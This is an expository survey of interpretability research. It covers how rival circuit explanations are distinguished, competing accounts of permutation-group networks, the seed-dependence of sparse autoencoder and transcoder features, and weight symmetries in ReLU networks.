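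### A procedure for telling the sources apart

A stricter test should remove false explanations without hiding real redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping only A, only B, or both reproduces the output, and choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A alone and B alone. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A. The remaining circuit correctly includes both routes.

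For two circuits found in a real model, the experiments in this section suggest the following order:

1. Repeat each search on new prompts of the same kind. If the two circuits differ no more than repeated searches do, noise is enough to explain the difference.
2. Run the search on randomized copies of the network, and give each circuit its activations from other prompts in the task. The test is too weak if random networks produce equally good circuits, or if the answer stays the same when the exchange should have changed it.
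3. Test each circuit on the other's prompts. If both fail, the network probably handles the two kinds of prompt differently, and the explanations are complementary. If both succeed, there could be one mechanism or two.
4. In the full network, ablate the edges that only the first circuit has, then those that only the second has, then both sets. Compare the damage with that from random sets of the same size. Genuine degeneracy is likely if the network survives either ablation but fails after both. If it survives all three, it doesn't need any of these edges.
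5. If there are signs of degeneracy, repeat the ablation of the first circuit while freezing the second at its normal activations. A parallel route will still produce the answer, while an idle backup will not.

The copying circuits pass the third step, but the fourth remains unresolved because the ablations removed whole circuits, including the shared edges. The same is true of the two low-overlap IOI sheaves in GPT-2 small. The freezing test on that model's name movers, described earlier, was a version of the last two steps, and its results suggested backup heads rather than two complete circuits running in parallel.

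## One network explained with different high-level variables

Researchers can agree about which neurons matter and still disagree about what they compute. In 2023, two groups reverse-engineered the same kind of small network trained on the same task, and each published a different algorithm for it. The network had only one hidden layer and mathematicians understand the task completely, so the disagreement probably doesn't come from the model's size or from poorly defined behaviour.

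### Combining permutations

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of items. Swapping the first two letters of ABC gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so the order matters. Three items have six permutations, including the one that changes nothing. Doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing one of the six, and each can be undone. These properties make the six permutations a group, which mathematicians call S3.

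The disputed networks learned S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five items. They take any of the 14,400 possible pairs of permutations and have to output the single permutation with the same combined effect. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on one input to a number that depends on the other, then applies a ReLU. The output layer turns the neurons' activations into a score for each of the 120 answers. Explaining these networks requires working out what the neurons' numbers represent and why the right answer gets the highest score.

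### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and then multiplies the product by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. The trace of the result, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is largest for the right answer. If S3 is represented by 3×3 matrices of 0s and 1s, the trace counts the items left in place, so the right answer scores 3 and the wrong ones score 1 or 0.

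In their main S5 network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss. One of them, the sign, records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, uses 4×4 matrices. The same two accounted for almost all of the input weights. The researchers could also extract the product's matrices from the hidden layer. Removing the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 that would result from giving all 120 answers equal scores.

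In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They argue that the network tests whether the combined permutation belongs to certain sets called cosets. A coset is built from a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the full one, such as the permutations of three items that leave the third in place. Applying the same further permutation after each member of the subgroup gives a coset. If that further permutation swaps the items in second and third place, the coset contains every permutation that moves the third item to second place.

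A neuron can test for such a set by addition. For example, it might test whether two permutations of three items together move the first item to third place. The permutation applied first moves that item to place p, and the other moves the item in place q to third place, so the first item ends up third exactly when p = q. The neuron could receive 2, 0 or −2 for p = 1, 2 or 3, and −2, 0 or 2 for q = 1, 2 or 3. The sum is then zero exactly when p = q. The ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect those. When either neuron fires, the network can rule out every answer that moves the first item to third place. In S5, 25 tests of this kind are enough to identify any permutation.

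Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six items. For more than 99.2% of the neurons, they found a subgroup whose cosets helped explain the neuron's values, and most of these neurons were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

Much of the evidence for matrices is also evidence for cosets. Two permutations share a coset of the kind described above if both move a given item to the same place, so the number of cosets a candidate shares with the right answer is the number of items they both move to the same place. In S3 this number is 3 for the right answer and 1 or 0 for the others, which equals the trace. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link, so scores that match the trace can't show that the network multiplies matrices. Ablations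 don't help much to distinguish the two accounts either, because both depend on the same weights.

Stander and colleagues found no sign of the matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where it only involves 1 and −1. They also found that neurons concentrated on the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was about zero for neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups, even though many of these neurons belonged to the same representation. This favours the view that the network works with cosets, but it doesn't explain why each neuron also fits a single representation so well.

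### Interventions that pass without cosets

Stander and colleagues tested their account by altering the networks and checking that performance changed as they expected. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so a network trained on it can't be using the coset algorithm.

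| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

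Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups. Replacing the ReLU reduced the loss in both, a result that Stander and colleagues had said the matrix account does not predict. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that they didn't is weak evidence for it.

### An account that includes both

Wu and colleagues found a structure in the weights that explains why both descriptions fit. They call it a ρ-set, which is a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ (rho) rearrange among themselves. For S3, the set can be the three corners of an equilateral triangle, which the 2×2 matrices of the standard representation rotate and reflect onto each other. For S5, it can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

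In a complete circuit, every ordered pair of vectors b and b′ in the set has a neuron, or several that act as one. For inputs x and y, the circuit gives a candidate answer z the score

score(z) = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′)

where the sum runs over all pairs and a is a fixed direction shared by all the neurons. The term b · ρ(x)a is a weighted sum of the entries of x's matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It also depends only on which vector of the set x connects with b, so it is the same for every permutation in a coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties must have this form.

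The S3 triangle shows how the formula picks the right answer. Let x and y both be the permutation that changes nothing, and let the corners' positions along a be 1, 0 and −1. Three pairs of corners then have active neurons, with activations of 1, 2 and 1. If the corners are one unit from the centre, b · b′ is 1 for the same corner and −0.5 for different ones. The right answer moves no corner, so every active pair still has two different corners and the score is 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 2. Each wrong answer makes at least one active pair coincide, which lowers its score. Two wrong answers score 0.5 and three score −1. The network therefore finds the answer by elimination, as in the coset account, but the numbers it uses come from matrices.

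This account also explains a puzzling result from earlier work by Chughtai and colleagues, who found that networks learn the standard representation of S5 much more often than another representation that also uses 4×4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Ranking the representations of S5 from most to least often learned gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their smallest ρ-set, from smallest to largest.

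### Explanations as proofs of accuracy

Wu and colleagues then tested how much of the network each account explains. They wrote a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false, so the verifier cannot take it on trust. It works as follows:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
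2. Calculate the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealized network.
3. Use the difference between the two sets of weights to limit how much the real network's scores can deviate from the ideal ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible deviation.

If the ideal margin is 5 and the deviation can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right on that pair. If the deviation could reduce it by 6, the verifier can't count the pair as correct, even if the network gets it right.

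Testing all 14,400 pairs directly would give the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful here only if it saves work. The ρ-set formula saves work because its symmetry gives every pair of inputs the same margin, so the verifier needs to run the idealized network only once. Verification took 0.75 seconds on average, not counting the time needed to find the explanation, compared with 2.20 seconds for direct testing.

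The 100 networks trained on S5 had an average accuracy of 100.0%. The ρ-set verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and 0% for most of the others, with an average of 50.4% across all 100. A verifier based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. The coset account requires a neuron's inputs to cancel on certain pairs but doesn't specify how large they are on the others, so the verifier has to assume the worst case. The matrix account has a bigger gap, since it doesn't specify how ReLUs multiply matrices.

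Wu and colleagues found by inspection that the ρ-set account was wrong for 45 of the 100 networks, because either the direction a differed between neurons or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The account also failed for 48% of networks trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5, the even permutations of five items. All the S5 networks nevertheless fit both earlier descriptions of individual neurons, so those descriptions can be true of a network whose algorithm nobody has fully explained.

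A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation because the idealized weights must be close to the real ones, which is stricter than requiring the outputs to match. It doesn't prove that the explanation is unique, because two descriptions of the same idealized network would have the same guarantee. A low guarantee is harder to interpret, since turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices. Wu and colleagues accept that their coset verifier may have been too pessimistic for this reason.

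### Four algorithms for one question about prices

*Interpretability at Scale* compared four candidate algorithms in Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, and these also differ in their variables. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $3 and $8, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Each of the four algorithms would solve the task perfectly, and the researchers used a version of distributed alignment search to look for each one's variables in seven layers.

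| Algorithm | Variables sought in the network | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and Right Boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit; whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% |
| Mid-point Distance | The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket Identity | The range as a whole | 72% | about 60% |

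The two boundary algorithms fit far better than the others, and the gap is even larger relative to random directions. The directions for Left Boundary also reached an IIA of 95% on a range that the search had not used. Those for Left and Right Boundary kept an IIA of 83% when the model had to answer "True" or "False". As a control, the researchers searched a copy of the model with random weights. Its IIA reached 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but fell to zero on the robustness checks.

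The search covered only tokens from the first digit of the price onwards, so Alpaca might store the range as a single variable earlier in the prompt.

### Accounts that hold for some inputs

An IIA of 70% might mean that an algorithm is wrong, or that the network uses it on only some inputs. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest group of inputs on which every interchange between two members gave the predicted result. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* extends this idea by assigning different inputs to different algorithms.

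The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x + y + z. In the first four layers, they could locate each number separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the complete sum. In the layers between, every partial sum had an imperfect IIA, and x + y had the highest. This makes sense because the model processes its input from left to right, so it has access to x but not z when it processes y.

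In a combined account, the model might add x and y first on some inputs, and y and z first on others. Inputs that fit neither order go to a default account, which has no intermediate steps and is always faithful because it describes nothing inside the network. The strength of a combined account is the number of inputs that do not go to the default. Strength trades off against IIA because assigning more inputs to an algorithm with intermediate steps creates more chances for the account to be wrong. In the addition task and a Boolean one, combined accounts were stronger than single algorithms at every level of IIA.

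Two algorithms that conflict as explanations of all inputs can both be right if each covers a different subset. But dividing the inputs this way also makes it easier to fit noise, so researchers should test the division on new inputs. An imperfect IIA doesn't prove that the model switches between algorithms. The model might compute a blurred version of x + y on every input, with the success of an intervention depending on which two inputs the researcher exchanges.

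The same trade-off makes it unfair to rank accounts by IIA alone. Left Boundary scored higher than Left and Right Boundary in Alpaca, but it is less detailed. In the addition task, an account whose only variable was the complete sum had perfect IIA at every layer, even though it doesn't specify the order of addition.

### Coarser descriptions and real rivals

Two accounts are real rivals if they predict different outcomes for some intervention. If they agree on every intervention that both cover, and one account's variables can be calculated from the other's, then one is simply a coarser description, much as one broad feature can stand for several narrower ones in a larger feature dictionary. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* gives the formal condition for M\* to be a correct simplification of M:

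τ(M_i(b)) = M\*_ω(i)(δ(b))

Here b is an input and i is an intervention, while δ, τ and ω translate inputs, complete states and interventions, respectively, from M into M\*. Intervening on M, the detailed account, and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on M\*.

Left Boundary is a coarser version of Left and Right Boundary. Suppose the range is $3 to $8, the price is $2, and a researcher sets the lower-limit variable to the value it would have if the price were $5. Both accounts predict that the answer changes from no to yes. Only Left and Right Boundary predicts what happens when the upper-limit variable changes.

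Left Boundary and Bracket Identity conflict if they describe the same location. Suppose the input is a price of $5 and a range of $3 to $8, and the activation at that location is replaced with its value for a price of $7 and a range of $6 to $9. If the location records whether the price is above the lower limit, the value is "true" in both cases and the answer stays yes. If it stores the range, the model now compares $5 with $6 to $9 and answers no. The two accounts could both be true if they describe different locations, since a network may store the range in one place and the result of a comparison in another.

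In the group dispute, the observations about neurons were compatible. The coset account predicts that a neuron's input stays the same when one permutation replaces another from the same coset. The matrix account allows this but doesn't predict it, because it doesn't specify which combination of matrix entries each neuron receives. The accounts disagreed about how the hidden layer combines its inputs, and neither described that step in enough detail for an experiment to decide between them. David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate what a system computes from how it does so, would not remove this disagreement, because both accounts are about how the network computes.

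Two accounts can also both pass the test when neither is a coarser version of the other, as do the two four-neuron accounts of the XOR network worked by hand earlier. One separates h2 from the other three neurons, and the other divides the four into pairs. The only interchange that fits both groupings replaces all four neurons at once, and both accounts correctly predict that the network will then give the source input's answer. More interchange interventions on the accounts' own variables would not help to choose between them.

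## Feature dictionaries that differ from run to run

In the disputes over permutations and prices, people chose the variables. Many explanations of language models instead take their variables from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model trained on the language model's activations. If researchers retrain the SAE from a different random starting point (seed), they can get a different list of variables, even though the language model hasn't changed.

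### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

Single neurons are often hard to label because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction will have one meaning:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The encoder (the first line) turns x into a list f with one number for each feature in the dictionary, and most of these numbers are zero. The decoder (the second line) multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. In its standard form, training minimizes

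loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, keeps most features inactive. Directions must have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using longer directions and smaller entries of f. A TopK SAE has no penalty and instead sets all but the k largest entries of f to zero.

Neither version of the loss depends on what the network later does with x. An explanation may include an "Einstein" variable because the network uses one, or because such a variable compresses the activations efficiently.

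### Two dictionaries for the same shapes

Suppose a network represents a coloured shape with four numbers, for red, blue, square and circle. A red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). One dictionary has a feature for each colour and each shape, and another has a feature for each combination.

| | Separate dictionary | Combined dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features | red, blue, square, circle | red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
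| Active features per input | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction of a red square | 1 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.41 × (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Loss if λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all four inputs perfectly, but the L1 penalty gives the combined one a lower loss. In a TopK SAE with k = 2, both have a loss of zero, so the random starting point may determine which one training produces. If the data contained only red squares and blue circles, two combined features would be enough, and nothing in the data would separate colour from shape.

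Suppose the next layer's output depends only on whether the object is red. An explanation based on the first dictionary has one arrow, from "red", while one based on the second has two, from "red square" and "red circle". Both give the right answer for every input, but they lead to different edits, because removing "red square" also removes the shape. A patch of red with no shape, (1, 0, 0, 0), would distinguish the dictionaries, because the combined features always add equal amounts of colour and shape.

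### Training again with a different seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, trained on the same MLP block of Pythia-160M. The training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seed. The researchers paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

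Two SAEs trained on the Pythia block shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 58% chance of being unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would be unmatched in all eight, so some features are much less reproducible than others.

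A similarity of 0.7 can't be a coincidence in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but it is a loose standard for calling two features the same. In the shapes example, "red" and "red square" have a similarity of 0.71, and the two dictionaries can be paired so that every feature passes the threshold, even though only one of them separates colour from shape. Real matches seem to be closer than this. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched features. The correlation between "red" and "red square" would be 0.58 if all four inputs were equally common.

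The largest of these studies measured how often each feature comes back. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
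|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 90.2% |

Increasing k, the number of features allowed to be active at once, improved the TopK dictionaries' reconstruction but made them less reproducible. This would be expected if a larger k creates more ties like the one in the shapes example. Lim and colleagues found a larger drop in Pythia-70M, where 64% of features were stable at k = 64 but only 3% at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were almost never active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable.

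### Dictionaries of different sizes

The size of the dictionary is another arbitrary choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some size yields canonical features, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small.

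Stitching compares SAEs of two sizes by inserting features from the larger one into the smaller one. If a feature improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE probably had that information already and it is now counted twice. Features with no counterpart in the smaller SAE above a similarity of 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 features without such a counterpart in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, so its dictionary was incomplete.

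Larger dictionaries also divide existing features more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became three features in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. But some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Representing three colours and three shapes separately takes six features, while representing every combination takes nine, so an SAE can merge them only if its dictionary is large enough.

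The researchers then trained another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one dictionary. It broke the "Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Large dictionaries therefore contain features that can be broken down further. But the breakdown is rough, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The parts it finds presumably depend on its size too.

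In this study, the features an SAE learned depended much more on its size than on the seed. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a counterpart. Paulo and Belrose attribute such high figures in earlier work to smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty.

### Consistency scores

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that researchers should measure and report consistency between runs, and that a high level is achievable. To score consistency, they pair the features of two dictionaries one to one and average the pairs' cosine similarities, ignoring signs. They trained seven types of SAE on two models and reported the best setting for each.

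| Type of SAE | How it limits active features | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | keeps the k largest for each token | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | keeps the largest across a batch of tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | uses a separate on-off gate for each feature | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | BatchTopK with smaller dictionaries nested in larger ones | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | changes the penalty during training | 0.61 | 0.57 |
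| JumpReLU | learns a threshold for each feature | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard | L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The score is an average similarity, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the features match. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the score would be 0.8, but only half the pairs would pass the 0.7 threshold.

The ranking also contradicts the other two studies, which found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK. Dead features, which are almost never active, may explain part of this. Song and colleagues found many of them in their standard SAEs, and a dead feature's direction is unlikely to match between runs. Their best TopK setting on Pythia also used a low k (20), which helps consistency. The best penalty for the standard SAE on Pythia was the strongest they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. Consistency also depends on more than the architecture,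 since JumpReLU scored 0.49 on one model and 0.74 on the other.

Song and colleagues also tested the score on artificial data with 80 known features. SAEs with 160 features recovered the true ones almost perfectly (0.95) but agreed less with each other (0.77). The extra features probably explain the difference, because the first score covers only the best 80 matches and the second covers all 160. Two dictionaries can therefore both contain the true features and still disagree, and it is hard to tell which features are extra without knowing the true ones.

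### What a new seed can reveal about the network

Disagreement between dictionaries shows that the SAE's loss and data do not determine a single dictionary. It is not evidence of degeneracy in the network itself, because the network's weights and activations are the same in every run. Some of the disagreement may come from exact or near ties in the loss. Some may come from poor optimization, and Paulo and Belrose blame the loss function's many local minima, where training can get stuck. In the GPT-2 study, longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

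Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the network uses a feature either. With an L1 penalty, the combined dictionary has the lowest loss in the shapes example, so well-trained SAEs would keep finding "red square" even if every later layer used only the colour. Agreement can also come from the set-up, such as a shared seed. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection, which may partly explain why an earlier study succeeded in matching features between layers of those models.

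Stable features do reflect something about the trained network, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatically generated descriptions of the random network's features could still score highly, so a convincing description is much weaker evidence than stability that a feature reflects something about the trained network.

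A more direct test is whether matched features do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) ablates each feature in a matched pair and compares the effects on the output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Rare features, shared subspaces and usefulness

One defence of SAEs is that unstable features are rare and unimportant. In GPT-2, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable features did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation.

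However, a feature's rarity only weakly predicts whether it is unstable. Lim and colleagues found that ranking features by how often they were active placed a stable feature above an unstable one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking them by how close their directions were to those of their nearest neighbours raised this to 82%, with features in crowded regions more likely to recur. Paulo and Belrose also found unmatched features with clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Removing such a feature would barely change the average loss, but the feature might matter a great deal to an explanation of how the model handles legal citations.

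Another defence is that different dictionaries describe the same subspaces with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions among one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes a similar argument about curved structures. If a model stores the days of the week around a circle, for example, different SAEs could divide the circle at different points and all describe it correctly.

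This is a good reason to think that many unstable features are more than noise, but it only partly supports explanations based on them. The unstable features in GPT-2 effectively occupied about 60% of the dimensions of the activation space, which is too many to serve as one variable in an algorithm. Researchers could treat a small shared subspace as a single variable, but they would have to give up the separate labels inside it.

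The third defence is that features can be useful without being canonical. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose call SAE features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs can be useful even when their features are not reproducible. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29% of their features strictly matched. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but 2% of features matched.

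That supports the defence for tasks such as compression, but it makes good performance weak evidence that the features are the network's own. Some of the usefulness is also in doubt. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites studies in which random features did as well as trained SAEs on several common tests, and in which simple classifiers outperformed SAE-based ones. Song and colleagues add the practical objection that if features don't recur, researchers have to interpret them again after every training run.

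### Attribution graphs built on transcoders

The choice of dictionary matters most when features are the nodes of a circuit. Researchers often build such circuits with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) showed that transcoders split the influence of one feature on another into a part that depends on the input and a part that depends only on the weights.

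*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to build an attribution graph for a single prompt from the features. The researcher replaces each MLP block with its transcoder and adds back the transcoder's error, so the output stays the same. Freezing certain parts of the calculation makes each feature's direct effect on later features and the output linear and easy to compute. The researcher then keeps the most influential nodes and edges.

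The added error term makes the replacement model match the original model's output on that prompt with any transcoder, even a bad one, so an exact match is no evidence that the graph has the right nodes. A large error term would at least be a warning, but two transcoders with equally small errors could still give different graphs.

Transcoders also vary between seeds. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained pairs of them on a layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted features whose encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity above 0.7. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, roughly 2%. In most of the configurations tested, more than half of the recurring features corresponded to single neurons of the original MLP block, which researchers could have read from the network without training a transcoder.

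These results describe whole dictionaries, whereas an attribution graph uses only the features that are active and influential on one prompt, and those may be more stable than the rest. No published study seems to have rebuilt the same graphs with transcoders trained from different seeds. New graphs with different nodes would be real rivals, in the sense used earlier for algorithms, only if they predicted different results for some intervention on the original model.

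## What many equivalent weight settings imply

Retraining a feature dictionary gives a new description of a network whose weights stay the same. A network's weights can also change while it computes exactly the same function. Some of these changes only express the same circuit with different weight values, while others produce the same outputs through a different circuit.

### Three changes that leave the function intact

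The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. If two neurons swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same total. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, so the four-neuron XOR network worked through by hand earlier has 24 equivalent versions.

A ReLU neuron also allows rescaling, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. If its input weights w and bias b grow by a factor of c and its output weight v shrinks by the same factor, the two changes cancel:

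(v/c) × ReLU(c(w·x + b)) = v × ReLU(w·x + b)

In the XOR network, h2 = ReLU(A + B − 1) has an output weight of −1. With c = 2, h2 becomes ReLU(2A + 2B − 2) and its output weight becomes −0.5. When both inputs are true, its activation is 2 instead of 1, but it still contributes −1 to the output.

Reordering neurons within a layer leaves a network's output unchanged for any activation function, but rescaling their weights changes the output for smooth functions such as tanh and sigmoid, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. With tanh, reversing the signs of all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

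Attention heads have more freedom. A head multiplies one token's activations x by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and another token's activations y by W_K to get a key. The attention score is the dot product of the two, xW_Q(yW_K)ᵀ = xW_QW_Kᵀyᵀ. Now replace W_Q with W_QM and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, where M is any invertible matrix:

W_QM × (W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_QMM⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ

Suppose the query is (3, 1) and the key is (2, 4), so the score is 6 + 4 = 10. If M adds the query's first coordinate to its second, the query becomes (3, 4) and the key becomes (−2, 4). The score is still −6 + 16 = 10. GPT-2 small has 64 coordinates per query, so M contains 4,096 freely chosen numbers for each head. Many newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the distance between the tokens, so M must commute with the rotations, which leaves far fewer choices.

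### Recovering weights from a function

In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that the function of a tanh network with one hidden layer determines its weights apart from changes like these, provided that no smaller network computes the same function. If such a network has four hidden neurons, they can be arranged in 24 orders with 16 combinations of signs, so exactly 384 weight settings give the same function.

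ReLU networks are more complicated. The function 3 × ReLU(x − 2) is flat up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 3. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can find the bend and the slope, but can't distinguish this neuron from 1 × ReLU(3x − 6), which is the same neuron rescaled. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), by Rolnick and Kording, extends this idea to deeper networks. Each neuron has a boundary in the input space where it switches on, and a later neuron's boundary can bend where it crosses an earlier one's. If the boundaries of every two neurons in adjacent layers cross, and some technical conditions hold, the network's function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling the neurons.

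Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call any further freedom a hidden symmetry. One kind arises when a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the next are never active together. The weight between them then either multiplies zero or feeds a neuron that outputs zero, so small changes to the weight don't affect the network's output.

Grigsby and colleagues prove that some weight settings have no hidden symmetries in networks where every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. They credit Phuong and Lampert with a 2020 proof of the same result for networks where each layer is no wider than the one before. In both cases these settings fill a region with positive volume, so random weights have some chance of being among them. But settings with hidden symmetries also fill such a region in every ReLU architecture with a hidden layer.

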